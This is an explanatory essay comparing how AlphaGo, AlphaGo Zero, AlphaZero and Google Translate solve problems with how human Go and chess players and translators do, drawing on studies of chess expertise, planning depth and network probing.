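# How AlphaGo, Google Translate and other domain-specific AI systems solve problems differently from people

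## What it means to solve a problem differently from a person

A domain-specific, or narrow, AI system can do only the one kind of task its developers built and trained it for. DeepMind's AlphaGo plays Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one, but it cannot play chess or read a sentence. The version of Google Translate that Google introduced that year translated text from one language to another but could not play Go.

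AlphaGo and Google Translate do jobs that people also do, but even when they do them as well as a person, or better, they work only partly in the same way. The differences matter in practice because people's long experience of how human players and translators go wrong is a poor guide to a system that goes wrong for other reasons.

### Networks, training and search

AlphaGo and the 2016 version of Google Translate both contain neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it. Its input is a list of numbers: for a Go position, this could be one number for each of the 361 points, with 1 for a black stone, −1 for a white stone and 0 for an empty point. The basic unit of the network multiplies each input x by an adjustable number w, its weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and applies a simple function f to the sum:

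output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

A common choice of f replaces negative sums with zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Many such units side by side form a layer, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs of the next. The last layer outputs the answer, such as a probability for each possible move. A large network has millions of weights or more. Nobody sets them by hand, and a single weight rarely corresponds to anything a Go player would recognise.

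Training sets the network's weights, which start out random. To train a network on examples, developers collect inputs paired with the right answers, such as positions with the move that a strong player chose, or sentences with a human translation. The training program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output is from the right answer. For each weight, it then calculates whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and it shifts the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After millions of repetitions, the network imitates the examples fairly closely, including their faults.

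Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, needs only a score. In a simple version, a program plays a game to the end, and training then makes its moves more likely in future if it won and less likely if it lost. The program can play against a copy of itself, which is called self-play. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019), a survey of contests between people and programs, describes the early success of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM. Its network learned through self-play to predict who would win from each position. Its last version lost a 40-game series to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point. For some opening rolls, players also gave up a risky move that was then popular and adopted the one TD-Gammon rated higher.

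Search happens after training, when the program has to choose a move. The program tries a move on an internal copy of the board, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those, building a tree of possible continuations. Since it can rarely follow every branch to the end of the game, it needs a quick estimate of how good a position is. Suppose move A leads to a position scored 5 and move B to one scored 3, so A looks better. The program then examines the replies to A and finds one that lowers the score to 1. A good opponent will choose that reply, so A is now worth 1 and B looks better, at least until the program examines the replies to B. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on this kind of search, with special hardware and an evaluation crafted by human experts. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks.

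### The same answer and the same method

Two people can use different methods to tell whether a year is a leap year. One checks whether the number divides by four, and the other applies the full Gregorian rule, which also excludes years ending in 00 unless they divide by 400. The two methods agree on every year from 1901 to 2099, so no test that uses the birth years of living people could tell them apart. They disagree on 2100, which divides by four but is not a leap year.

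A Go program that agrees with professionals on ordinary positions may likewise be following a different rule from theirs, and nobody can simply read what its rule is. The agreement is good evidence that the program can handle ordinary positions, but weak evidence about its method, and so about what it will do in rare ones. Canaan and colleagues discuss the roboticist Rodney Brooks's warning that people tend to infer competence from performance. Someone who watches a program play the best Go in the world expects it to manage on a board of another size, or to play at least passable chess. With most of the techniques in use when the paper was written, it could do neither without further training.

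Disagreement proves little about method either, since two masters who think in much the same way may still choose different moves. A comparison has to go behind the answers. The cases that follow therefore put six questions to each system, the points of comparison, which are a working device for these cases and not an established scale:

- What is its goal? A Go program may aim only at winning, by however little, while a teacher across the board may choose a slower move because a pupil will learn from it.
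- How did it train? TD-Gammon learned from games against itself, whereas most people begin with someone explaining the rules.
- What is its internal representation? A chess master remembers a king and the pawns around it as one familiar group; in a network, a researcher has to look for anything similar in the activity of many units.
- What does it compute at the moment of decision? Deep Blue ran through millions of positions before a move, and a grandmaster may compare three or four candidates.
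- How does it behave on unfamiliar inputs? A Go player who has only ever used the full-size board can sit down at a smaller one and play sensibly, which a program may be unable to do.
- What signs of uncertainty does it give? A translator can put a query in the margin, while a fluent sentence on a screen looks the same whether the system's probabilities were high or low.

### How chess players choose a move

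Much of the research on expert play concerns chess and begins with de Groot's *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978), first published in Dutch in 1946. De Groot ran his sessions between 1938 and 1943, when he was a psychology student and an international chess player. His subjects included grandmasters and two world champions. He showed each player an unfamiliar position from a real tournament or match game and asked him to think aloud while finding and playing a move as though the game were his own. De Groot expected the masters to choose better moves and calculate deeper than weaker players, but he found that they only chose better moves.

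The second result became famous, though its main statistics compare only five grandmasters with five experts on one position. The psychologist Dennis Holding objected that such a small sample could easily miss a real difference. Gobet (1998), in *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, gave the same position to 48 Swiss players in four groups of twelve. They too thought aloud, for up to 30 minutes. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, which rise and fall with results against rated opponents, and they count depth in plies, each a move by one side.

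| Group (Elo range) | Average depth, in plies | Positions examined | Different first moves considered | Minutes of orientation before the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 5.0 | 58.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Experts (2000–2200) | 4.6 | 58.3 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 3.7 | 56.8 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 2.9 | 33.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Average search depth rises with strength, by about 0.6 ply for every 200 Elo points, though in pairwise comparisons only the masters and the Class B players differ reliably from each other. The number of positions examined does not differ reliably between groups. The masters stand out more for considering few first moves, about three, compared with six or seven for the Class A players.

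How much a strong player searches also depends on the position. Campitelli and Gobet used complex positions and found that skill strongly affected both how deeply players searched and how many positions they considered. Their figures for strong masters were sometimes ten times those of earlier studies. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, tested 22 players, including six grandmasters, on two positions. Their grandmasters and international masters searched faster than the weaker players, but the overall pattern fitted de Groot's conclusions. His claim needs some qualification, but even ten times the figures in the table is a tiny amount of search compared with Deep Blue's.

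If masters do not get their advantage mainly from looking at more positions, they must be better at picking which ones to look at. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) looked for the source of this skill in what players see at a glance. They showed a master, a good amateur (Class A) and a beginner a position for five seconds, then had each rebuild it from memory on an empty board. With middle-game positions of 24 to 26 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were shuffled at random, the master's advantage vanished, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

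Chase and Simon proposed that the master remembered chunks, familiar groups of pieces that he could store and recall as single items, rather than simply having a better memory. They timed the players as they placed the pieces to find where one chunk ended and the next began. Successive pieces placed within two seconds of each other tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour. After longer pauses, these relations occurred about as often as expected by chance. In the middle-game positions, the master's first chunk averaged 3.8 pieces and the beginner's 2.4. More than three quarters of the master's chunks were of three types: chains of pawns, castled kings with their defenders, and clusters of pieces of one colour.

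One of the chunk theory's predictions was wrong. If everyone's short-term memory has the same few slots, the master should have recalled larger chunks than the others but no more of them. He also recalled more chunks, 7.7 against the beginner's 5.3. Later research qualified the result with random boards too. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, pooled studies from several fields and found that experts keep a moderate advantage even on shuffled material. The chunk theory can accommodate this, because a few familiar groups appear by chance in any shuffle.

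Chunks help players choose moves as well as remember positions, because players associate some chunks with moves that tend to work in such positions. This is how a master can "see" a good move before calculating anything. It also makes skill depend on familiarity with the type of position. *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge* recounts an experiment by Bilalić and colleagues in which players who specialised in particular openings recalled positions and solved problems much better when the positions came from their own openings. The gap was large enough that a grandmaster outside his specialty would play only like a master.

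### Measuring how far ahead people plan

Players who think aloud may leave things out, or say things only because someone is listening. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, instead inferred players' planning from their moves. They used a relative of noughts and crosses in which two players fill a four-by-nine board and the first to get four in a row wins. People learn the rules in a minute, but the game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ possible unfinished positions.

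The researchers adapted their model of the human player from AI. It scores a position by counting simple features, such as unfinished rows, and then runs a search like the one with moves A and B above, following the most promising line first and dropping poor branches. To make the model fallible, the researchers added random noise to the scores and a chance of missing a feature. They fitted the model to each person's moves and used it to calculate that person's planning depth, which is the length of the best line in the model's search tree.

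The model fitted in this way predicted 40.8% of moves it had not been fitted on. Observers who tried to tell its play from human play were right 55.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Both results concern only which moves were chosen. The model also loosely predicted how long people spent on a move and which squares they looked at, which is stronger evidence about their method. A search algorithm from computer science is therefore a fair description of what people do in this game.

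Thirty participants then played five sessions against computer opponents and gained about 90 Elo points. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of those points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. Planning depth also increased among 1,000 users of a mobile version of the game who had each played at least 100 games. The best-fitting depths, four to six moves, are greater than players reported, and players work out the later moves only loosely. The exact depths depend on the model, particularly its rule for when to stop searching, but depth increased with practice under a range of such rules.

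Search and chunks are compatible explanations, although this result seems to favour search. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) discusses it as part of the long debate between the two. In a memory test, experts at four-in-a-row were better at reconstructing exactly those features that the model uses to score positions. Someone who recognises the features faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of features to matter more in chess or Go, because many of the important ones are not obvious and take long experience or a teacher to learn. That is a conjecture, and Go players could differ from chess players in ways that none of these experiments would show.

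### How translators read, draft and revise

Translation has no equivalent of a winning move in Go, and researchers mainly study the process of translating, which the finished text doesn't show. Keystroke-logging software records every key press, deletion and pause while a translator works. An eye tracker records which words the translator looks at in the source text and the emerging translation, and for how long.

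A human translator's work has roughly three phases: a first look at the source text, a draft, and a revision. Translators divide their time among these phases very differently. Some read the whole text before they type anything, while others start on the first sentence almost at once and do most of their reading as they go. While drafting, they look back and forth between the two texts, often reading a little ahead of what they are typing. They type in bursts and tend to pause longer when they have a problem to solve. They start making corrections well before the draft is complete, and a decision near the end can lead them to change a word on the first page.

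A log records that a translator paused for eight seconds over a word, but not whether the cause was the meaning of the source, the tone of the translation or an interruption. Researchers depend on translators' own accounts for the reasons, such as the one the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has given of his practice, and these accounts have the same weakness as de Groot's protocols. The human baseline for translation is therefore less exact than the one for chess. Still, it is clear enough that translators alternate between reading and writing and can revise anything until they hand the text over.

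### What a fair comparison requires

Canaan and colleagues list seven ways a contest between a person and a program can be unequal: what each side perceives, what actions it can take, its experience of the game, the ready-made knowledge it can access, its computing power, its psychological state, and its common sense about the world. They conclude that a completely fair match would require a machine practically equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human. They also observe that people praise the skill of a player who remembers more openings or calculates further than a rival, but see the same advantage in a machine as cheating.

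Whether an advantage should count depends on the question. There is no reason to handicap the program if the goal is the strongest possible player, but anyone trying to learn whether it has a better method or only more of some resource has to compare the resources each side had.

Information is often the easiest to equalise. In Go and chess, both sides see the whole position. In the video game StarCraft II, DeepMind's program AlphaStar beat two professionals while it could observe the entire visible map at once. The developers then made it move a camera around the map, as people must, and this version lost a live match to one of the two, though one match cannot show that the camera made the difference. Background information can also be unequal. Kasparov complained that he had not seen Deep Blue's earlier games, while IBM's team had concentrated on openings they expected to meet against him.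 However, none of the preparation aimed specifically at him came up in the 1997 match.

When a person and a program are compared with equal time per move, a result at one time limit may not hold at another. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave people 5, 10 or 20 seconds a move, they planned more deeply at the longer limits but played no better, apparently because they also overlooked more. A program that searches may gain far more from the same extra seconds.

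A person who plays three games a day for thirty years completes about 33,000, while self-play programs can train on millions. But the person also starts with language, schooling and perhaps a teacher, which a count of games leaves out. Energy use is also hard to compare. A human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, but nobody can say what share of that goes into the game, and for both people and programs it is unclear how much of the energy spent on learning should be included.

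For questions of safety, the most important part of comparing programs with people is to give both the same unfamiliar inputs, with the same warning or lack of it. Otherwise, we can't tell whether a failure is peculiar to machines. A program's defeat in a strange position doesn't prove that its understanding is shallow, because unfamiliar positions make people do worse too. Chess masters lose most of their advantage in recall when the pieces are shuffled, and specialists play worse outside their own openings. People also tend to approach a new game more simply than a practised one. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* contrasts an "Intuitive Gamer" with an expert model that searches about five moves deep. The number of attempts also matters, because an attacker can keep exploiting the same mistake in a program whose weights no longer change, whereas a person who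 has lost twice to the same trick will probably watch for it in the third game.

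## AlphaGo: how it chose its moves against Lee Sedol

Go starts on an empty board, and a player may place a stone on any free point where two lines cross. Stones never move once placed, but they can be captured. The empty points next to a group of connected stones are its liberties, and if the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The ko rule stops the players from capturing single stones back and forth forever. The game ends when both players pass. The Lee Sedol match used Chinese rules, under which each player counts their own stones and the empty points they surround. White also gets 7.5 points, called komi, to compensate for moving second, and the half point makes a draw impossible.

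A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position and a Go player about 250. Go games also last longer, so the tree of possible moves is far larger. Deep Blue's approach had not worked in Go because of the size of this tree and because nobody knew how to write a good formula for who is ahead. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) describes how AlphaGo dealt with both problems. A policy network picks out the moves worth examining, a value network estimates who will win from a given position, and a tree search combines the two.

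### Learning to propose moves

DeepMind first trained a policy network, which assigns a probability to every legal move in a position, to imitate human players. It learned from 29.4 million positions in 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the top of the server's scale. After three weeks of training, the move it rated most probable matched the human move in 57% of the positions held back for testing. The best earlier system matched 44.4%.

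The second stage was self-play. A copy of the imitation network played 1.28 million games in a day against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. It received a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and no reward before the game ended. The new network beat the one it had started from in more than 80% of games. Without looking ahead, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, which simulated 100,000 continuations for each move.

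AlphaGo played better when its search used move suggestions from the weaker network, trained to imitate people, than from the stronger one, trained by self-play. Silver and colleagues presume that this is because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play trains a network to find the single best one. AlphaGo therefore began each search with an estimate of what a strong human player would do, and the stronger network served mainly to train the value network.

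### Learning to judge positions

The value network also takes a position, but it outputs one number between −1, a certain loss, and +1, a certain win. On this scale, 0 is an even game and 0.2 is a 60% chance of winning.

The developers first tried to train AlphaGo's value network on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by a single stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the games instead of learning to judge new positions. Its average squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on unfamiliar ones. The developers then generated 30 million self-play games and took just one position from each. This reduced the gap, with errors of 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on unfamiliar ones.

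The value network was trained to predict the winner of games between two copies of AlphaGo's own policy network. It therefore learned who wins when AlphaGo-like players finish the game, which only approximates who would win with perfect play. The version that faced Lee was slightly different. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* reports that it had larger networks, and that its value network learned from fast games in which AlphaGo also used its search. The program improved through several rounds of this training, but its opponents were still versions of itself.

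### The tree search

AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, which grows its tree one pass at a time. Each pass starts at the current position and follows moves already in the tree until it reaches the edge. At every step it takes the move a with the highest score:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Q(a) is the average value of the positions that earlier passes reached through move a. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploration. P(a) is the prior probability that the policy network gave the move, N is the number of passes through the position so far, n(a) is the number that took this move, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. A likely move gets a large bonus at first, but the bonus shrinks with each visit, so the search keeps choosing the move only if its results are good. The search applies the same rule at the opponent's turns, from the opponent's side.

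At the edge of the tree, AlphaGo evaluated the position in two ways. The value network gave its estimate v. A much cruder policy, which matched human moves only 24% of the time but took 2 microseconds instead of 3 milliseconds, also played the game out to the end, and the result z was +1 or −1. AlphaGo gave the two equal weight:

V = 0.5v + 0.5z

The program then updated the average of every move on the path to include V and started the next pass. When time ran out, it played the move with the most visits. The visit count is more reliable than the average, because a move with only three visits may have a high average just from three lucky playouts.

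Silver and colleagues tested how much each part of AlphaGo contributed by running a tournament between incomplete versions of the program, with five seconds per move. Fan Hui, the European champion AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 in October 2015, had a rating of 2,908 on the scale used to rate these versions.

| Version of AlphaGo (one machine) | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Policy network, value network and playouts | 2,890 |
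| Policy network and playouts | 2,416 |
| Policy network and value network | 2,177 |
| Policy network alone, no search | 1,517 |

The imitation network alone is more than 1,300 Elo points weaker than the complete program. The two ways of evaluating positions also help offset each other's errors. The value network estimates the result of a game between strong players, while the playouts produce an actual final score, but from much weaker play.

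### How the search reaches a very unlikely move

The formula never rules out a legal move entirely, as a small example shows. The numbers are invented, except for DeepMind's two constants. Suppose a position has three legal moves and the search has passed through it 10,000 times, so √N is 100. The policy network gave move C a prior of 1 in 10,000, and the search has not tried it yet. For simplicity, an untried move counts as an even game.

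| Move | Prior P | Visits n | Average value Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 7,500 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| B | 0.3999 | 2,500 | −0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| C | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

C's bonus was only 0.005 after the first hundred passes, but it has since grown with √N. Meanwhile, A and B have lost most of their bonuses and turned out to be ordinary moves. AlphaGo therefore tries C on the next pass.

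Suppose the value network gives the resulting position 0.2 and the playout ends in a win. V is then 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.6, and C's score rises to 0.625, so the search immediately returns to C. If C's average later settles at 0.12, a 56% chance of winning, it still beats both other moves. After about 7,500 more passes, when the prior has little effect, C has the most visits and the program plays it.

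If that first playout had ended in a loss, V would have been −0.4. With these numbers, the search would not have tried C again until the position had more than two million passes. The real program differed in some details, for example by running many passes in parallel. But the search still rarely tries a move with a low prior, so it may find a good one late or not at all.

### Why winning moves can look slack

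AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, whatever the margin. Suppose one move wins by 20.5 points in 90 of 100 continuations and loses by 1.5 in the other ten. A second move wins by half a point in 97 and loses by 10.5 in the other three. The first move is better by about 18 points on average, but its average reward is 0.80 and the second's is 0.94, so AlphaGo plays the second.

To a spectator counting territory, the second move looks slack because it gives up available points. Professionals who are ahead also simplify the game and accept a smaller margin, so AlphaGo's play differs from human play in degree. Most people would still like to win comfortably, and a margin of several points protects them against their own miscounting, whereas AlphaGo's reward did not depend on the margin of victory.

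The same goal can produce strange moves when the program is behind. AlphaGo treats losing by two points and losing by forty as equally bad, so it doesn't try to lose by less, as a player who cares about the score would. A move that works only if the opponent blunders can then rank highest. The program resigned when it estimated its chance of winning at below 10%.

### Fewer positions than Deep Blue, many more than a person

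Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second. According to Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo evaluated thousands of times fewer positions in its match against Fan Hui, but chose them more carefully and judged each one more precisely. They suggest that this approach is "perhaps closer to how humans play".

AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, allows a more exact comparison. During training it made 1,600 search passes per move in about 0.4 seconds, and each pass normally evaluated one new position. That is roughly 4,000 positions a second, about 1/50,000 of Deep Blue's rate. But the chess masters in Gobet's study examined only 58 positions on average before choosing a move. Like strong human players, AlphaGo relies on a few plausible moves and a quick judgement of the result, but it searches far more positions than they do.

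AlphaGo and human players can also agree on a move. In one informal game against Fan Hui, AlphaGo's search predicted a reply that he did not play, but in his commentary afterwards he preferred it to his own move.

### Move 37

Lee Sedol and AlphaGo played five games in Seoul in March 2016. Each player had two hours per game, followed by three overtime periods of 60 seconds. Lee lost the first game. AlphaGo played Black in the second, and move 37 of the game was its shoulder hit on the fifth line from the edge.

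A shoulder hit is a stone placed diagonally above an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge. DeepMind's *Innovations of AlphaGo* quotes the proverb behind the usual practice, which says that the fourth line brings influence, the third territory and the second only defeat. A shoulder hit is normally played on the fourth line against a stone on the third, so the opponent gets a modest strip of territory and the attacker gains influence over the centre. A shoulder hit on the fifth line gives the opponent an extra row. Michael Redmond, an English-language commentator and professional of the top rank, 9 dan, wrote in the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's fifth-line move surprised him and that he was fairly sure it surprised Lee too.

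Google put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, "based on our data". The figure is presumably an estimate by the policy network, which had learned from games on a server, rather than a count of how often professionals had played such a move in similar positions. It fits the way the search works. The program started by giving the move a very low probability because a human was unlikely to play it, but the results of its look-ahead outweighed that.

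According to the American Go E-Journal, DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis said after the game that AlphaGo had estimated a high chance of winning from about the halfway point, while the professional commentators could not tell who was ahead. The game lasted 211 moves, so the halfway point came well after move 37, and the estimate does not show how much that move improved AlphaGo's chances.

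In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) calls the move decisive and says that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, an essay on the match, disputes that the move won the game, citing an expert commentary in which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. Lee also seemed to make mistakes near the end because he was short of time. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later Go program, would have played exactly the same shoulder hit after one other exchange of moves. The move was probably very good, but the case that it decided the game is much weaker.

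A simpler explanation for the stone's later usefulness than planning a hundred moves ahead is that positions with a stone there tended to turn out well for Black in many continuations, and one of those happened. The stone's usefulness doesn't show that AlphaGo had planned that far. Its playouts did reach the end of the game, but with crude moves that bore little resemblance to what Lee would do.

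### Move 78

Lee lost the third game as well and played White in the fourth. AlphaGo held a strong position until Lee put a stone in the middle of the board at move 78. Google estimates the chance of this move, too, at 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo answered with a mistake, and Lee won by resignation after 180 moves.

In Twitter posts quoted in WGBH's *After three losses master go player scores a win against computer* (2016), Hassabis said the value network's output was about 70% at move 79 and fell sharply at move 87. For eight moves, four by each player, the network rated AlphaGo's position as favourable while it was getting worse.

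The low prior for Lee's move 78 can explain why the move was missing from AlphaGo's calculations. The search would have given it few visits, for the same reason that move C in the example had to wait for its first. But the low prior can't explain the 70% estimate at move 79, because Lee's stone was on the board by then and the prior for playing it no longer mattered. Either the value network misjudged the positions that followed, or the search missed strong continuations later in the sequence, or both. Under the published design, the surprise could also have made matters worse, because AlphaGo kept only the part of its search tree that lay beyond the opponent's actual move. After a reply it had hardly examined, it had to start almost from nothing, without the thousands of passes it could build on after an expected reply.

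A human professional will usually stop and think after a surprising move. The published version of AlphaGo also had a rule for taking extra time, but it applied when the most-visited move in the program's search was not the one with the highest value, whether or not the opponent's last move was unexpected.

The 70% was an estimate of who would win, and no second number showed how far to trust it, so it would have looked the same in a position the network judged well. The commentators had a similar difficulty judging AlphaGo's moves, since a strange move by a stronger player may be an innovation or a blunder. AlphaGo's strangest move in game two was good, but its reply to Lee in game four was bad. The uncertainty lasted longer in game five, which AlphaGo won after 280 moves. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that an early move looked like a mistake but might have been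 a creative new idea. The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* reported a clear mistake in the bottom right corner, which Redmond thought had lost AlphaGo only about five points.

### AlphaGo Zero

The version of AlphaGo that played Lee first learned from human games, so its unusual moves departed from habits it had learned from people. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. It was given the rules and started with random weights in a single network that combined the policy and value networks.

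Its training turned the search into a teacher. In each self-play position the program searched first, and the resulting visit counts were usually a better guide to the best move than the network's own first guess. Training then adjusted the network to reduce this error:

error = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

Here z is the eventual winner, +1 or −1, and v is the network's prediction of it. The sum covers all moves a, where π(a) is the share of the search's visits that went to a move and p(a) is the probability the network had given it. The first term shrinks as the prediction gets closer to the actual result, and the second as the network's move probabilities get closer to the search's. The full formula also adds a small penalty for large weights. A better network makes the next search stronger, and that search gives the network better targets to train on. AlphaGo Zero used no random playouts.

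After three days of training, in which it played 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. The games were played under the time limits of the Seoul match. AlphaGo Zero ran on four of Google's specialised processors, compared with 48 for the earlier version.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves more accurately than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training. The developers infer that AlphaGo Zero may have learned a strategy that is "qualitatively different to human play". The result shows that predicting experts' moves and playing well are separate skills. It is weaker evidence of a different kind of strategy, because a player can choose different moves while using the same method.

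Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned matches human knowledge. After three hours of training, it played greedily to capture stones, much like a human beginner. By 19 hours, its games showed the basics of keeping groups alive, building influence and taking territory. It also discovered several standard corner sequences that professionals use. After 47 hours, it played one of these more than any other, but later it more often played a variation that was new to professionals.

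Teachers show beginners ladders early on, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only much later in its training, which surprised its developers. In a ladder, one player chases a stone across the board. Each time the stone extends, it has two liberties (adjacent empty points), and the attacker takes one away, so the chase zigzags towards the far edge. It ends in capture unless another of the defender's stones lies in its path. Anyone who has seen a ladder can follow the diagonal with a finger and check for such a stone.

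One likely reason is that a person learns the ladder as a rule that applies however long the chase is. The network represents the board using small neighbourhoods, but it has to connect a stone in one corner with a fight in another. A search can follow the chase move by move, but it reaches the result only after many forced moves. The earlier AlphaGo didn't have to solve this problem because its developers included the outcome of ladders in its input.

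### Was move 37 creative?

On Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page, Lee Sedol says he believed AlphaGo was merely a machine calculating probabilities until one of its moves changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says. A sceptic could reply that AlphaGo played the move because it received the most visits in the program's search, and that this fully explains the choice without creativity.

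The reply that "the search chose it" correctly describes the process. The formula and the averages explain how AlphaGo can play a move with a tiny prior, and the full program played much better than the policy network alone, which shows how much the search mattered. But a Go player can't learn from this reply why the move was good. AlphaGo chose the move because the positions that followed it scored well, and half of each score came from a value network, which outputs only a number.

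Search and judgement also overlap more than the reply implies. Without any look-ahead, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui. Adding search raised the rating to 5,185. The network had learned its instant judgements by imitating millions of earlier searches. The research on chess and four-in-a-row found that people also combine learned patterns with look-ahead, so a definition of creativity that excludes anything produced by search would exclude much of human play.

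There is less support for the idea that move 37 was beyond human understanding. A probability of 1 in 10,000 measures how rarely people would play a move, and most legal moves in most positions are rare because they are bad. Lee found move 78, which had the same estimated probability, during a game. Players could also describe what move 37 did. It influenced the centre and the upper side, and according to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Lee gave up his preferred reply because he felt he had to defend there.

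DeepMind gives a similar explanation of another game, in which AlphaGo played six stones along the second line, which a Go proverb associates with certain defeat. The stones gained only four points of territory, but they kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo then wore down White's influence from both sides. Explaining a move afterwards is easier than finding it, and the explanation may not match what the network computed. A stricter test is whether people can use the idea in new positions, and professionals did later adopt some of AlphaGo's openings.

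If creativity means producing something both new and good, move 37 was creative, at least within the conventions of professional Go in 2016. Hassabis sets a higher standard for what he calls true invention, which would require a system to devise a game as deep and elegant as Go, whereas people gave AlphaGo both the game and the definition of winning.

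## AlphaZero: which of its chess concepts people share

AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi through self-play guided by tree search, and became superhuman at all three. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, so it was not taught that a queen is worth more than a rook or that an exposed king is in danger. AlphaGo's first network could have picked up human concepts by imitating people, but any human concepts in AlphaZero's network must have come from self-play.

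### Reading a concept from a network's activity

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used probes to look for human chess concepts. A probe is a simple model trained to read one fact about a position from the numbers inside a network. AlphaZero's chess network has 20 main layers, and each outputs 16,384 numbers. The probe takes a weighted sum of these numbers. Training changes the probe's weights but not AlphaZero's. It also penalises large weights, so the probe relies on only a few of the numbers.

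For this purpose, a concept is any rule that turns a position into a number. "Bishop pair" is 1 if a player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. "Mobility" scores how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. The researchers took some concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program, and programmed another 116 themselves. They trained the probes on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested them on other positions. For most concepts with a range of values, the score was

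r² = 1 − (the probe's squared errors) / (the squared errors from always guessing the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0.

The probe has to be simple because the board already contains the answer to every such question. A powerful model could work out from the pieces alone whether White can take Black's queen, so its success would show nothing about AlphaZero. A weighted sum can't do this reliably, because a capture depends on combinations of attackers and the pieces in their way. McGrath and colleagues also tried the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained version of AlphaZero's network. If a probe fails on both but succeeds on the trained network, training has made the concept easier to read.

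### Which concepts appeared, and when

The probes read many concepts poorly until about step 32,000 of the million training steps, then improved quickly. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) report in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, the longer preprint of the study, that one probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position with an r² above 0.75 from step 64,000 onwards. Other probes could detect whether the player was in check, could capture the enemy queen or faced checkmate on the next move. Detecting that checkmate takes one move of look-ahead.

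A concept that can be read from AlphaZero's network may still play no part in its judgement, so the researchers also tried to use the human concepts to predict the network's estimate of who would win. When they used only the difference in piece counts, the best-fitting weights after 128,000 training steps were close to the values in beginners' books: one for a pawn, three for a knight or bishop, five for a rook and nine for a queen. When they used broader concepts, material (the value of the pieces) and space were the first to contribute, at 2,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility became important only from about step 32,000. People also start with piece values, though usually because someone teaches them.

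Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, found a similar order by studying games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training, before he saw the other results. The version from step 16,000 misjudged material in complex positions, while the one from step 32,000 judged it well. By step 64,000 the program was better at judging king safety, and by step 128,000 it predicted much more accurately which attacks would succeed.

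Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, the short forcing sequences that win material or give checkmate, before slower positional play. A test found only a small difference. Between training steps 32,000 and 64,000, AlphaZero gained about 365 Elo points in games from tactical openings and 343 in games from quiet ones.

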